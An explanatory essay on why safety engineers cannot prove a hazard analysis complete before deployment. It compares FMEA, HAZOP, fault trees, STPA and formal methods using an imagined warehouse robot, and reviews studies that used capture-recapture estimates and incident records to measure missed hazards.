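# Why a hazard analysis cannot be shown to be complete before deployment, and what incident reports reveal

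## What a hazard analysis is and what it is used for

A hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, based on a description of that system. Engineers usually begin it while the system exists only as drawings and diagrams, and return to it when the design changes. Their findings determine the safety requirements designers have to meet, the tests the test team runs, and how much risk somebody has to accept before the system goes into use. Aviation, chemical processing, medicine, nuclear power and defence work in roughly this way, each with its own standards. Robot makers mostly follow the machinery standard ISO 12100, but *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) describes its procedures as quite generic, and researchers have adapted methods from other industries to compensate.

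### Hazards, failure modes and accidents

An imaginary robot carries shelving units around a warehouse at two metres per second. Detection software searches the images from its forward-facing camera for people. When the software finds someone within five metres, a speed controller slows the robot to 0.3 metres per second. A floor supervisor can pause and restart the robot from a tablet. Real warehouse robots have similar arrangements. *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (2025) describes one in which three levels (green for clear, yellow for warning, red for critical) govern how the robot behaves. The older practice was to keep robots and workers apart with barriers.

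A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm if the surroundings are unfavourable. For this robot, one hazard is travelling at full speed with a person less than five metres away. Nobody will be hurt if the person stays out of the robot's path. The safety engineers Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain that the definition excludes the harm itself because designers control the system but often not its surroundings. For example, the designers of a nuclear plant can prevent the hazard, a release of radioactive material, but they can't control which way the wind blows.

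A failure mode is a particular way in which a part, a function or an interaction goes wrong. For example, dust settles on the camera lens and the software receives a grey blur. That failure mode can produce the hazard, but not on a night shift when nobody is in the building. If the robot then runs over a worker's foot, that is an accident, whereas it is a near miss if the worker jumps clear. "Incident" covers both, as well as the robot driving into a mannequin in the test hall. Other industries use "mishap" or "adverse event" for some of these, which causes confusion when people compare records.

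### Four ways through the same robot

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through the parts of the system and asks how each can fail and what would follow. Three rows for the robot might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Dust covers the lens | Software finds nobody; robot keeps full speed | Robot stops when the picture loses contrast |
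| Speed controller | Freezes on its last command | Robot passes a person at two metres per second | Independent timer cuts the power |
| Brakes | Pads wear thin | Robot is still moving fast when it reaches the person | Wear sensor and regular inspection |

The analyst reasons forward from a cause to its effects. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (Gleirscher and Carlan, 2017) gives the method's objective as finding single-point failures, which are single faults that are dangerous by themselves. The analyst finishes at the end of the parts list.

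A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what the system should do. The chemical company ICI developed it in 1963, according to Ladkin (2005), in *Ontological Analysis*, and the procedure has changed little. A team picks a representation of the system, identifies the objects in it and their properties, and asks what would happen if each property went beyond what the design intended. Short guide words prompt the discussion. In a chemical plant, "more" applied to temperature gives a vessel that is too hot, and "reverse" applied to flow gives product running backwards through a pipe. The robot's intended behaviour is to slow to 0.3 metres per second when a person comes within five metres, and a team might get these from it:

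| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause and consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Late | The robot slows after a delay | A crowded picture takes longer to process; each second lost uses up two of the five metres |
| Less | The robot slows, but only to one metre per second | A heavy load on a sloping floor; the robot hits a person harder than the designers assumed |
| Other than | The robot slows for something that isn't a person | A jacket on a hook; the robot behind runs into it |

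The number of entries grows quickly. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) applied the method to a robotic walking frame that helps elderly patients stand up. That task had nine conditions, such as the robot being in front of the patient and the battery having enough charge. Combining them with six guide words gave 54 possible deviations to discuss. In one, the patient tries to stand while the robot is out of position, and falls. Guiochet also warns about the initial choice of properties, because "all the study relies on it".

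A fault tree runs the other way. The analyst names one unwanted event, the top event, and works back through its causes, joining them with OR gates (any one cause is enough) and AND gates (all of them must occur together). Take the robot's hazard as the top event, T, and suppose a person is nearby. Let B stand for brakes that don't respond, C for a camera picture too poor to use, D for detection software that misses a person in a good picture, and S for a supervisor who doesn't press pause in time. Then:

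T = B or ((C or D) and S)

The smallest combinations of causes that bring about the top event, which engineers call minimal cut sets, are B alone, C with S, and D with S. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) describes the usual way to estimate the top event's probability, which is to calculate the probability of each cut set and add them up. With invented probabilities for one shift of 0.0001 for B, 0.01 for C, 0.02 for D and 0.5 for S, and assuming the causes are independent, the total is 0.0001 + 0.005 + 0.01, or about 1.5 per cent. Nearly all of it comes from the camera and the software, so better brakes would hardly change the total.

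But this tree has no branch for a frozen speed controller, which the FMEA table lists as a possible failure. If the supervisor's pause signal also passes through that controller, a freeze alone would cause the top event. Because the branch is missing, the sum treats the probability of this as zero. Stamatelatos and colleagues acknowledge that the faults in a tree "are not exhaustive" and cover only what the analyst judged realistic.

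System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method that Leveson and Thomas teach, looks at commands. The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what gives orders to whom and what information comes back. In the warehouse the supervisor commands the speed controller, the controller commands the motor and brakes, and the camera and its software report back. For every command the analysts ask whether it could be dangerous to leave it out, to give it at all, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or keep it up too long. A few answers:

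- The speed controller does not give the slow command when a person is within five metres.
- The speed controller stops giving the slow command too soon, while a person within five metres is bending down behind a pallet.
- The supervisor gives the restart command while someone is still standing in the aisle.

The last step is to ask how each of these could come about. The pallet case can happen with every part working. The image is sharp, the software correctly finds no visible person, and the controller follows its program. The fault is in the design, which treats "nobody in view" as "nobody there". Leveson and Thomas call a controller's internal picture of the world its process model, and a mismatch between that model and the world is one of the causes analysts look for when they use the method.

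Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, found much the same on a real project. Their two-armed robot holds patients with weak upper bodies in position for a breast X-ray. They drew up the procedure with radiographers, roboticists and patient representatives, then analysed it with STPA and a method derived from HAZOP for computer-based systems. Many of the hazards they found came from bad timing, premature actions and people misreading the robot's state, even though every component was working.

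In all of these methods, analysts work from a description prepared beforehand rather than from the warehouse itself. The description may be a parts list, a set of intended behaviours, a top event or a control diagram. If the diagram leaves out the sloping floor, the analysis will include it only if somebody remembers it. Stefanakos and colleagues point out that the analysis also loses much of its value if the finished system differs from the design the analysts studied.

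### From the hazard log to the decision to deploy

Engineers record the findings of a hazard analysis in a hazard log. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) defines it as a continually updated record of a system's hazards, accidents and the sequences that lead to them. When an entry no longer applies, engineers mark it closed rather than deleting it.

The engineers first rate the risk. Under the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E Standard Practice System Safety* (2012), an accident that could leave someone with a permanent partial disability, such as a crushed foot, has "critical" severity. If it is likely to happen at some point in the robot's life, its probability is "occasional", and the two ratings together make the risk "serious". The engineers then look for a control. The standard ranks the options, starting with removing the hazard altogether, followed by changes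 to the design, added safety devices, warnings, and finally signs, procedures and training. For severe hazards, it advises against relying only on that last group, which would include a cleaning rota. *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025) lists a cleaning rule as the control for dust in its risk table for a mobile robot, but the only consequence listed in that row is that the robot fails. Dust on the warehouse robot leaves it running with no useful picture, so the team wants a stronger control than cleaning.

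So the team writes a requirement that the robot must stop within one second when the contrast of the camera picture falls below a set level. A designer adds the check to the software. A tester coats the lens with dust of several thicknesses, drives the robot at a mannequin, and records the results in the log. If the results are good, the team lowers the probability to "remote" and the risk drops to "medium".

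The log entry, the requirement and the test result then go into the safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Gleirscher and Carlan follow the same steps for train doors. One failure mode they list is a door controller that calculates the wrong door position. This leads to a requirement that the controller detect inconsistent data, then to a fault-detection function in the design, and then to evidence that the function works. Each of these has its own place in the argument. Finally, someone with the authority to do so reads the case, accepts the remaining risk and lets the system into service.

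Now suppose nobody anticipated what happens when a fire alarm sounds during the day shift. Forty people hurry into the aisles. Every robot, carrying a shelving unit nearly as wide as the aisle, detects someone within five metres and slows to 0.3 metres per second. The robots are now in the way of the people trying to get out.

Leveson and Thomas describe a similar incident in Washington state, where a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars onto ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the device, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

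Any of the methods might have identified the fire hazard. STPA has the team ask whether giving the slow command could ever be dangerous, and a member who had once been through an evacuation might have answered "yes, in a fire". But if nobody gives that answer, the hazard doesn't enter the log. Then no one writes a requirement that robots clear the exits when the alarm sounds, and the tester has no such requirement to test. The safety case shows no gap either, because it covers the hazards in the log one by one and each has its evidence. The final sign-off also misses the hazard, since the acceptance that the Department of Defense requires applies to "known system-related hazards". A safeguard built for another purpose sometimes catches an unlisted hazard, but the obvious candidate here, the emergency stop, would leave the robots standing in the aisle.

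### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking whether a system meets its requirements, from validation, which is checking whether those requirements are the right ones. The robot that slows for a person in every one of a thousand trials has passed verification. It would pass again during the fire, because it is required to slow down near people.

The distinction also applies to a single control. A tester can verify that the software implements the contrast check as the designer specified, but the check may still be the wrong one, because a smear of oil might blur a person's outline and leave the contrast high.

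Spacecraft and airliners have crashed because of flaws in requirements that their software met. The Mars Polar Lander was supposed to cut its descent engines as soon as sensors on its legs signalled touchdown. Engineers knew to expect false signals as the legs unfolded, but the software requirements didn't mention them. According to Leveson and Thomas, the software processed the false signals as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. They also describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Its software blocked reverse thrust until switches registered weight on the wheels, a sensible protection against a pilot reversing the engines in the air. After a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the switches didn't register the weight, and the reversers stayed shut. The pilots, who expected the reversers to open as usual, added engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft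 sped up and hit a highway embankment.

In both cases, checking the software against its requirements would have found nothing wrong, because the mistake was in the requirements. They came from people's understanding of what could happen, and so does the hazard log. Whoever signs for the warehouse robot can ask for proof that every entry in the log has a control and that every control works. But the log can't show whether its makers have thought of everything or, if they say they have, how they know, and Ladkin asks both questions of any such analysis.

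## Two meanings of completeness, and which one can be checked

Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, refers to these two questions collectively as the completeness question. Engineers can sometimes answer it with a proof when they verify a formal design, but often can't when they validate the requirements. In Ladkin's view, HAZOP and FMEA don't provide an answer either.

Ladkin and Sieker (2014), in *Notes on Properties Needed in Software Safety Requirements*, distinguish two meanings of "complete". In the strong sense, requirements are complete if they deal suitably with every eventuality that occurs while the system operates. Most people in the field regard this as "all-but-impossible" because it would take perfect foresight. In the weaker sense, which Ladkin and Sieker call relative completeness, requirements are complete if they pass an exhaustive check against explicit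 written criteria.

The same distinction applies to a list of hazards. The list is relatively complete if it contains every hazard that can be expressed in a stated description of the system. It is absolutely complete if it contains every hazard that the system will present in real use. An assessor can check relative completeness by comparing the list with the description. To check absolute completeness, the assessor would also have to know the warehouse itself and what will happen in it. Ladkin and Sieker add that the criteria are a choice, and that they know of no proof that different criteria are equivalent. Two teams could list different hazards for the same robot and both truthfully report that their lists are relatively complete.

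Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, a report from Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, called completeness a necessity but asked only that analysts know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. Taylor thought no one had yet developed the theory needed to discuss this. The report also studied how complete one risk analysis procedure was in practice during a chemical plant's construction and later operation.

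### Listing every hazard the vocabulary can express

Ladkin's own method, which he published in 2005 as ontological analysis, aims for relative completeness that others can check. The ontology lists the objects in a system, their properties and the relations between them. This list fixes the vocabulary, and therefore what anyone can state about the system. Analysts use HAZOP's guide words to generate every accident and hazard they can state in that vocabulary. For each one, they work out the causes, choose a countermeasure, and repeat the causal analysis with the countermeasure in place to see whether it works.

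A very small vocabulary for the warehouse robot might have four items:

| Item | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Speed of the robot | Stopped, 0.3 metres per second, 2 metres per second |
| Camera picture | Usable, unusable |
| Person within five metres | Yes, no |
| Software reports a person | Yes, no |

That gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible states, and a team can discuss all of them in an afternoon. In four of the 24, the robot is travelling at full speed with someone within five metres, so the team marks those as hazardous. In two of those four, the software has reported the person, so the team looks for a cause further along, in the controller or the brakes. An assessor can count the states and confirm that the team skipped none, which isn't possible when a team lists hazards until it runs out of ideas.

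During the fire, a robot moves at 0.3 metres per second, its picture is usable, a person is within five metres and the software reports them. This is one of the 24 states, and the team reviewed it and marked it as safe. The vocabulary has no word for an alarm or an exit, so no one could use it to state that a robot was blocking the way out.

The team could add two yes-or-no items, one for whether the alarm is sounding and one for whether the robot is in an escape route. That would make 96 states, including the fire hazard. But each added item doubles the total, and adding twenty to the original four would make about 25 million states. Stuphorn, Sieker and Ladkin, in *Dependable Risk Analysis for Systems with E/E/PE Components*, require the first vocabulary to be small enough for engineers to consider every distinct statement in a reasonable time. They acknowledge that choosing this vocabulary,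 which means deciding what to leave out, takes some skill and that the method depends on the choice.

Ladkin adds detail gradually, a method computer scientists call refinement. The analysts start with a description simple enough to be almost obviously right. They add a little detail, prove mathematically that the new version still satisfies the old one, and repeat until they reach the actual design. His group tried this in the 1990s on a protocol for mobile phones. The first description was a queue, with one operation to add an item at the back and another to remove one from the front. His colleague Dirk Henkel wrote the chain of descriptions from the queue to the protocol, with about 100 pages of proofs. If the proofs are correct, any remaining question about completeness concerns only the queue.

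For the robot, the top requirement could be that it never travels at full speed with someone within five metres. The next level adds the camera, the software, the controller and the brakes. The proof then has to show that if a person is within five metres, the picture shows them, that if the picture shows them, the software reports them, and so on to the brakes. The first step fails because someone bending down behind a pallet can be within five metres and not in the picture. The proof also fails because the robot takes a moment to brake. It is still at full speed when someone first comes within five metres, so the design can't meet the requirement unless the robot detects people further away. The team learns both facts from trying to write the proof, but learns nothing about the exits, which the proof doesn't cover.

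Stuphorn and colleagues analysed the network that carries messages between a car's pedals, steering wheel and brakes, and measured what share of the deviations they found could be expressed in their vocabulary. They started with three objects, ten properties and one relation. Combining these 14 elements with 13 guide words gave 182 possible deviations, of which 59 made sense. The vocabulary could express only 32.2 per cent of the deviations they had found. They enlarged it twice, and the share rose to 84.25 and then 95.03 per cent. These percentages cover only deviations that the analysts had already put into words, so a danger that nobody mentioned doesn't lower them.

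Sieker's analysis of train dispatching shows what a team can gain from a good top description. It covered a German procedure for lightly used single-track lines and started from the rule that two trains may not occupy the same section of track, except in certain special circumstances. Sieker refined this rule through a series of proofs, and another engineer turned the result into program code and proved that the code matched it. Stuphorn and colleagues conclude that no risk remains in the program's logic. They place the remaining risk in the hardware, the communications, the compiler and human factors, such as whether people use the system as intended.

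### Three analyses of one interlock

In the mailing-list thread *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, Ladkin (2016) recalls a dispute over an example in Leveson (2011), *Engineering a Safer World*. Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, had used formal analysis to argue that the example's hazard analysis was incomplete.

In the talk *How to Prevent Disasters*, Jackson (2010) gives the example of a door that covers a power source. An interlock has to cut the power when the door opens, so that nobody touches the source while it is live. Jackson modeled this formally and checked it with Alloy, a tool that searches every case up to a chosen size for one that breaks the requirement. Alloy found that the source could be live and exposed at the start, because Jackson had not specified any initial conditions. After he added them, Alloy found that the controller could cut the power too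 late, after someone had opened the door and touched the source. Jackson then added an assumption that nobody touches the source within one step of opening the door, and Alloy found no more problems in a large but limited range of cases.

Jackson's automatic search found no problems, but Jan Sanders later analysed the same example with Ladkin's method and, by Ladkin's account, found features that Jackson's analysis had missed. Ladkin doesn't list them, and he is promoting his own method, so it is hard to know how much they mattered.

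Jackson dealt with the late power cut by adding an assumption about how quickly people move their hands, without changing the machine. Someone who moves faster than assumed will get a shock, even though the proof is still valid. Jackson acknowledges this kind of limit in a slide that lists what may be true when the analysis finds no flaws. The possibilities include a wrong assumption about the surroundings, a missing phenomenon or interaction, a badly expressed requirement, and a system that is actually safe.

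### The argument against verifying absolute completeness

The case against verifying absolute completeness can be set out in four lines:

1. A hazard analysis is a search of a description of the system.
2. Every description of a real system in use leaves something out.
3. No check inside the analysis compares the description with the real system.
4. So nobody can verify from the analysis that its list is absolutely complete.

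The conclusion is about what people can know. A description might omit only things that don't matter, such as the robot's colour, and a lucky team might list every hazard that ever arises. But nobody could tell that from the team's paperwork, because it would look just as finished as the paperwork of a team that had missed the fire.

This limit is logical, so more time or a faster computer won't remove it. Nothing about alarms follows from a description that doesn't mention them. The limit doesn't apply to purely abstract objects. Ladkin's queue has no properties beyond its definition, so its description omits nothing, although the radio equipment that implements it has other properties.

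A team can also look beyond the analysis by visiting the warehouse, talking to the night shift and running trials, and use what it learns to correct the description. More observation gives more confidence, so the limit is partly how much the team can observe. But no finite set of visits and trials can prove that there are no other hazards, because that claim covers every future use of the system. When failures are rare, even high confidence takes a lot of observation.

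### Attempts to widen the description

In the 2016 thread, Ladkin calls it "very odd" to say that completeness is impossible, when teams spend much of their time discussing it and any decent method comes with some test of relative completeness. He advises teams to state an objective criterion, show that they have found every hazard that falls under it, and then ask what the criterion doesn't cover. In a later message, he adds that a team can demonstrate relative completeness objectively to outsiders such as assessors.

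Ladkin is right about relative completeness, and the four-line argument doesn't contradict him. But his last instruction is to ask what the criterion doesn't cover, and there is no test for when the team has finished doing so. Answering that question depends on experience and imagination. Bennett (2016), a systems engineer who replied in the thread, tells school students that imagination is the most important attribute for his job. He expects a system to produce new hazards even after somebody thinks the list is complete.

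Besides searching a description, analysts bring their own knowledge of the world, which helps if they speak up. Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017), in *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems*, imagine a junior engineer at a meeting before a flight trial. He suspects that the pilot will have too many tasks and could get distracted, but he isn't sure it matters and says nothing. Leong and colleagues offer a checklist to draw out such worries. They compiled it from the literature on more than 30 safety-related topics and grouped the entries under human, organisation, technology, process, information and environment. They say that it "cannot claim to be complete" and warn against relying on it too heavily.

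Deciding where the description should stop is a separate problem. Ladkin and Sieker quote an example from the software writer Michael Jackson about a zoo turnstile that takes two coins per visitor. Its developers might expect the sequence coin, coin, pass to repeat. If they include the visitors in their diagram, they have to think about how visitors behave. For example, a teacher might put in forty coins while twenty children go through. Jackson's rule is to draw the boundary according to what the customer has responsibility for and authority over, so the diagram includes the visitors but not the lions. The rule is sensible, but in the warehouse it could easily exclude the fire, because the robot's customer may be the manager in charge of moving stock, while evacuation is the job of whoever runs the building.

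Leveson and Thomas go further, claiming that teams can use STPA to find "unknown unknowns" early in development that previously came to light only in operation. They also write that, because STPA covers software and human operators, the analysis includes "all potential causal factors in losses". In support they cite many comparisons with fault trees, HAZOP and other older methods, in which STPA found every causal scenario that the others found and many more, often ones that involved software or in which no part had failed. In some trials, the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found its cause.

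This is a good reason to use STPA, though it comes from advocates of the method. It doesn't support the word "all". If one team finds ninety scenarios and another finds sixty, neither knows how many exist. The trials with an undisclosed accident do check the analysis against a real accident, but only one that has already happened. What analysts found with STPA in those trials was unknown to the users of the other methods, which is a weaker sense of "unknown unknown" than the phrase suggests. The *STPA Primer* acknowledges that all hazard analysis depends on the analyst's idea of how and why accidents occur.

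Perhaps a team could cover every category of thing that a robot might meet, even if it can't list every instance. Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021) pursue this idea in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*. Their example is a robot waiter, whose designers think about customers and tables but may forget holes in the floor, children and guide dogs. Their method classifies environmental features by general characteristics, such as whether an object looks like a point or a line to the robot's sensors.

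Categories can be exhaustive without identifying a hazard. Everything in an aisle either moves or doesn't, so forty workers hurrying towards the exit in a fire would come under "moves", but so would a worker on an ordinary day. The danger in the fire comes from where the forty are trying to go, which the category doesn't include. Harper and Caleb-Solly say their original guide words lack "any objective proof of completeness". They looked for an existing formal ontology as a basis for them and found none with all the properties they wanted.

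### What a proof can establish about a real system

In another message, Ladkin points out that he has heard for thirty years that formal methods don't work. In that time, several firms have begun to deliver critical software that is demonstrably free of run-time errors, such as division by zero. That is an achievement, but programmers can define a run-time error entirely within the rules of a programming language, which they can't do for a hazard such as a blocked fire exit.

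In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, Leveson says that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". Two carefully built systems support this. The US National Security Agency commissioned Tokeneer, an experimental entry system with fingerprint readers, as a model of good development. Praxis, the company that built it, wrote a formal specification of about 120 pages. When Jackson's group translated the design into Alloy, they found a bug in the security property itself and another in the specification for unlocking the door. Ladkin and Sieker say that Leveson and Mats Heimdahl had verified and validated the requirements for TCAS II, which warns pilots of an impending collision. But Ladkin writes that a mid-air collision over Überlingen in 2002 exposed subtle inadequacies in the algorithms of such systems.

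Rae, a safety researcher at Griffith University, argues in the thread (2016) that formal modelling can make matters worse. In Rae's view, the more effort people put into making a model analysable, the less it resembles the real world, and the more likely it is that the safety problems lie outside it. The 24-state robot fits this description, because the team could check every state only by leaving so much out of the model. But formal reasoning also revealed the hidden worker and the braking time, so the trade-off doesn't always hold. Rae doesn't consider the problem insurmountable.

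Martyn Thomas (2016), the founder of Praxis, defends the formal approach. He replies that engineers have to be satisfied at some point that they understand what they are trying to do, and that writing it down formally can then only help, since tools will show them errors and inconsistencies. This is convincing for everything after that point, but Rae worries that they may be satisfied too soon. Rae also wanted evidence that companies design better systems when they use Ladkin's method, rather than reports from its developers on problems they had picked themselves. Ladkin responded by inviting anyone whose clients cared about relative completeness to get in touch.

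### Defences that need no named hazard

A team that can't list every cause of an accident can still protect people from the result. Suppose the loaded robot has a mass of 400 kilograms. Its kinetic energy, half the mass times the square of the speed, is 800 joules at 2 metres per second and 18 joules at 0.3. If the designers limit it to the lower speed at all times, a collision involves about one forty-fourth of the energy, whether the cause was dust, a pallet or something nobody imagined, but each journey takes nearly seven times as long. A fence that keeps people and robots apart also works without a list of causes.

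Ladkin's textbook chapter *Objects, Properties, Relations, Assertions* uses a diagram of a pressure tank from the process industries to draw up a vocabulary of 18 objects, including pipes, valves and the tank's contents. The diagram doesn't show the joints, so the analysts can't express the hazard of a badly riveted joint giving way under high pressure. The plant's owners can reduce the harm from a rupture, whatever its cause, by putting the tank inside a containment structure and keeping people out while it is running. The vocabulary can't express these measures either, so analysts who stayed within it wouldn't think of them.

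Another approach is to make the system fail into a safe state. Grazebrook (2016), an engineer at Airbus, mentions designs that default to the safe state when a function is lost. But the mechanism for this also has to be built, and it can fail too. Jackson's group studied the emergency stop at a proton therapy centre, where a button on a hand-held control was supposed to block the beam. In the existing design, the stop depended on the user interface, an event queue, the operating system and the file system, among other parts. Jackson's redesign gave it a separate unit. The group also found that the software that blocked the beam when someone opened the treatment room door could abandon the action if it failed to write a log entry. The centre did have a separate hardware safety system.

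These defences are the best practical answer to the argument because they make safety depend less on the list, although they don't make the list complete. Designers can do without a list of causes, but they still have to name the harm they want to prevent and decide which state is safe. For a collision, the safe state is a slow or stationary robot, which is the wrong state in the fire.

### Completeness as a claim in the safety case

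In a safety case, engineers can at least record doubts about whether the hazard analysis is complete. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems for a UK defence laboratory. The templates include a claim that the hazard analysis identifies all relevant scenarios. Engineers are asked to look for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might not be supported. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt it. One source of doubt they list is that the case is incomplete because certain hazards have not been treated.

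If someone on the warehouse project mentions the fire, that is a rebutting defeater for the completeness claim. The team can add the hazard to the log and design a control. If someone points out that nobody responsible for evacuating the building took part in the analysis, that is an undercutting defeater. The team can invite that person to the next meeting, but it must still judge whether this removes enough doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues call calculating confidence from such doubts "very much a research topic" and expect a qualitative judgement in many situations.

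The law may not require more. Bennett says that engineers only have to make their best efforts with up-to-date, accepted techniques. Harper and Caleb-Solly take a stricter view of the UK duty to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". On their reading, if a competent safety engineer could plausibly have identified a hazard, a developer who overlooked it can't say that the analysis covered everything foreseeable. A fire alarm during the day shift is an ordinary event, so the robot's makers would get little help in court from arguing that no list of hazards can be shown to be complete.

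## How many hazards analysts miss when it has been measured

Researchers need a second list of hazards to measure how many a team missed. Some have asked another team to analyse the same system, and others have used records of what went wrong. Either way, they can count only hazards that somebody eventually described, so they usually underestimate the share the team missed.

### Two workshops on one clinic

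For *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues ran two workshops on the same day for a London service in which pharmacists manage patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each workshop had a different group of three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and both groups worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks. One group used the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), a kind of brainstorming in which facilitators go through a task and ask what would happen if each step went wrong. The other used a healthcare version of FMEA.

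The SWIFT group listed 61 risks, of which 17 had a full match on the FMEA group's list, 11 had a partial match and 33 had none. The FMEA group listed 72 risks, of which 16 had a full match on the SWIFT group's list, 14 had a partial match and 42 had none. The match counts differ because one entry on one list sometimes covered two on the other. The FMEA group gave 12 of its risks the highest rating and wanted to analyse them further. None of these 12 had a full match on the SWIFT group's list, and seven had no match.

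Matching the entries takes judgement. One of those seven was "document incorrect dose", although the SWIFT group had listed the incorrect insertion of a dose in the patient's record, which sounds much the same. Two of the researchers first compared the lists separately and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They added the category of partial matches and settled the rest by discussion.

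The experiment also can't separate the effect of the methods from the effect of the people using them. The groups had different members, none of whom had used such methods before, and the FMEA group had six hours while the SWIFT group had two. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier test in which two teams used FMEA on the same process. The teams drew similar maps of the process but had only a few risks in common, so changing the people may be enough to produce a very different list.

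### Estimating the hazards on neither list

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, tagging and releasing them, and later making a second catch. If half the animals in the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about half the population. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, applied this method, called capture-recapture, to hazard logs, treating one team's hazards as the tagged animals and the other team's as the second catch.

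Let N be the unknown total, N1 and N2 the numbers that the two teams list, and N12 the number on both lists. If the teams work independently and every hazard is equally easy to find, the second team should find the same share of the first team's hazards as it finds of all hazards:

N12 / N1 = N2 / N

Rearranging this gives N = N1 × N2 / N12.

The data came from two contractors competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle. They had the same user requirements and safety standard, used analysts of similar experience, and spent 344 and 350 hours on the early safety tasks. An independent safety auditor compared their hazard logs halfway through the assessment phase. A second auditor, who hadn't seen the first one's results, compared them at the end.

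| Comparison | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | In common | Different hazards found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, with optional extras | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 83.6 |
| Midpoint, without the extras | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

The ministry later dropped the extras. Some of the hazards that only one contractor listed were ordinary. One contractor listed excessive vibration and the other listed inadequate ventilation. The first row implies that about 20 hazards were on neither list at the midpoint. By the end, the estimated total was within one hazard of the number the contractors had found together, and each appeared to have found 85 to 88 per cent of the total.

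Caseley and colleagues think the improvement may reflect a maturing process, which is plausible. But the number of different hazards fell from 56 to 46 even without the extras, so entries must have disappeared or merged. The second auditor may also have matched hazards more loosely. One contractor listed "human error" where the other had three entries: a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications. Treating these as a match raises the overlap and lowers the estimate.

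A more serious problem is that some hazards are easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, and each team has a 90 per cent chance of finding each of the 40 easy ones and a 10 per cent chance of finding each of the 60 hard ones. On average, a team finds 36 easy hazards and 6 hard ones, or 42 in total. The two teams have an average of 40 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 32.4 easy hazards and 60 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.6 hard ones in common, or 33 in total. The formula then gives 42 × 42 / 33, or about 53 hazards, when the true number is 100.

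In general, if the chance of finding a hazard has mean m and variance v across all the hazards, and both teams find the same ones easy, the estimate comes to about N × m² / (m² + v). This is right only if all the hazards are equally easy to find (v = 0), and any variation makes it too low. The invented figures (42, 42 and 33) are close to the contractors' final ones (40, 41 and 35), so the contractors' estimate of 47 could be compatible with twice as many hazards.

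If there were fifty more hazards that neither team could find because the description they share leaves them out, N1, N2 and N12 would not change, and the estimate would still be 53.

The estimate can also be too high if two methods lead teams to look in different places, or if the person comparing the lists fails to recognise the same hazard in different words, because both make the overlap too small. Potts and colleagues used a version of the formula that corrects for small samples, (N1 + 1) × (N2 + 1) / (N12 + 1) − 1, and counted each partial match as half a match. They estimated that 190 risks may exist. The two workshops had found about 110 between them, which would leave about 80 on neither list. Counting the partial matches as full ones would lower the estimate to about 150, and ignoring them would raise it to nearly 260. Because the estimate depends so much on the matching, it is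 only a rough indication that many risks were missing.

### Lists compared with incidents

An incident database can be used to check a hazard analysis against events recorded outside the analysts' workshop. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, used one to check the work of two FMEA teams at hospitals in the same English NHS trust. In 2009 the teams had analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers searched the trust's database for January 2006 to January 2009 and found 52 incidents, 22 of which fell within the scope of the analysis. Thirteen of the 22 (59 per cent) were of types the teams had listed. The other nine, of types they had not listed, were seven omitted doses and two prescriptions for the wrong route.

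The teams' misses are harder to excuse because the incidents had happened before they met. They could have identified omitted doses, the most common failure in their own trust's reports on these drugs, by looking at those reports. Shebl and colleagues conclude that FMEA teams are likely to need sources of information besides their own experience.

Twenty-two incidents is a small sample, and the 59 per cent would have been 91 per cent if the teams had thought of one more type of failure, omitted doses. A database also contains only what staff choose to report. The FMEA teams expected most of their failures to happen at least once a month, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams may have been too pessimistic, or many incidents may have gone unreported.

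Potts and colleagues also compared their workshops with earlier safety work at the clinic, which included root cause analyses, interviews and board meetings. The earlier work had identified communication with other health services, especially family doctors, as a main problem, and both workshops largely missed it. Neither group mentioned needle injuries, even though the service takes blood samples, or the possibility that a patient's paper and electronic records might differ. Potts and colleagues mostly blame the diagram used in both workshops. It covered the tasks under the service's own control, while the root cause analyses and interviews suggested that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services. The estimate of 190 can't include risks that both workshops missed because of the diagram.

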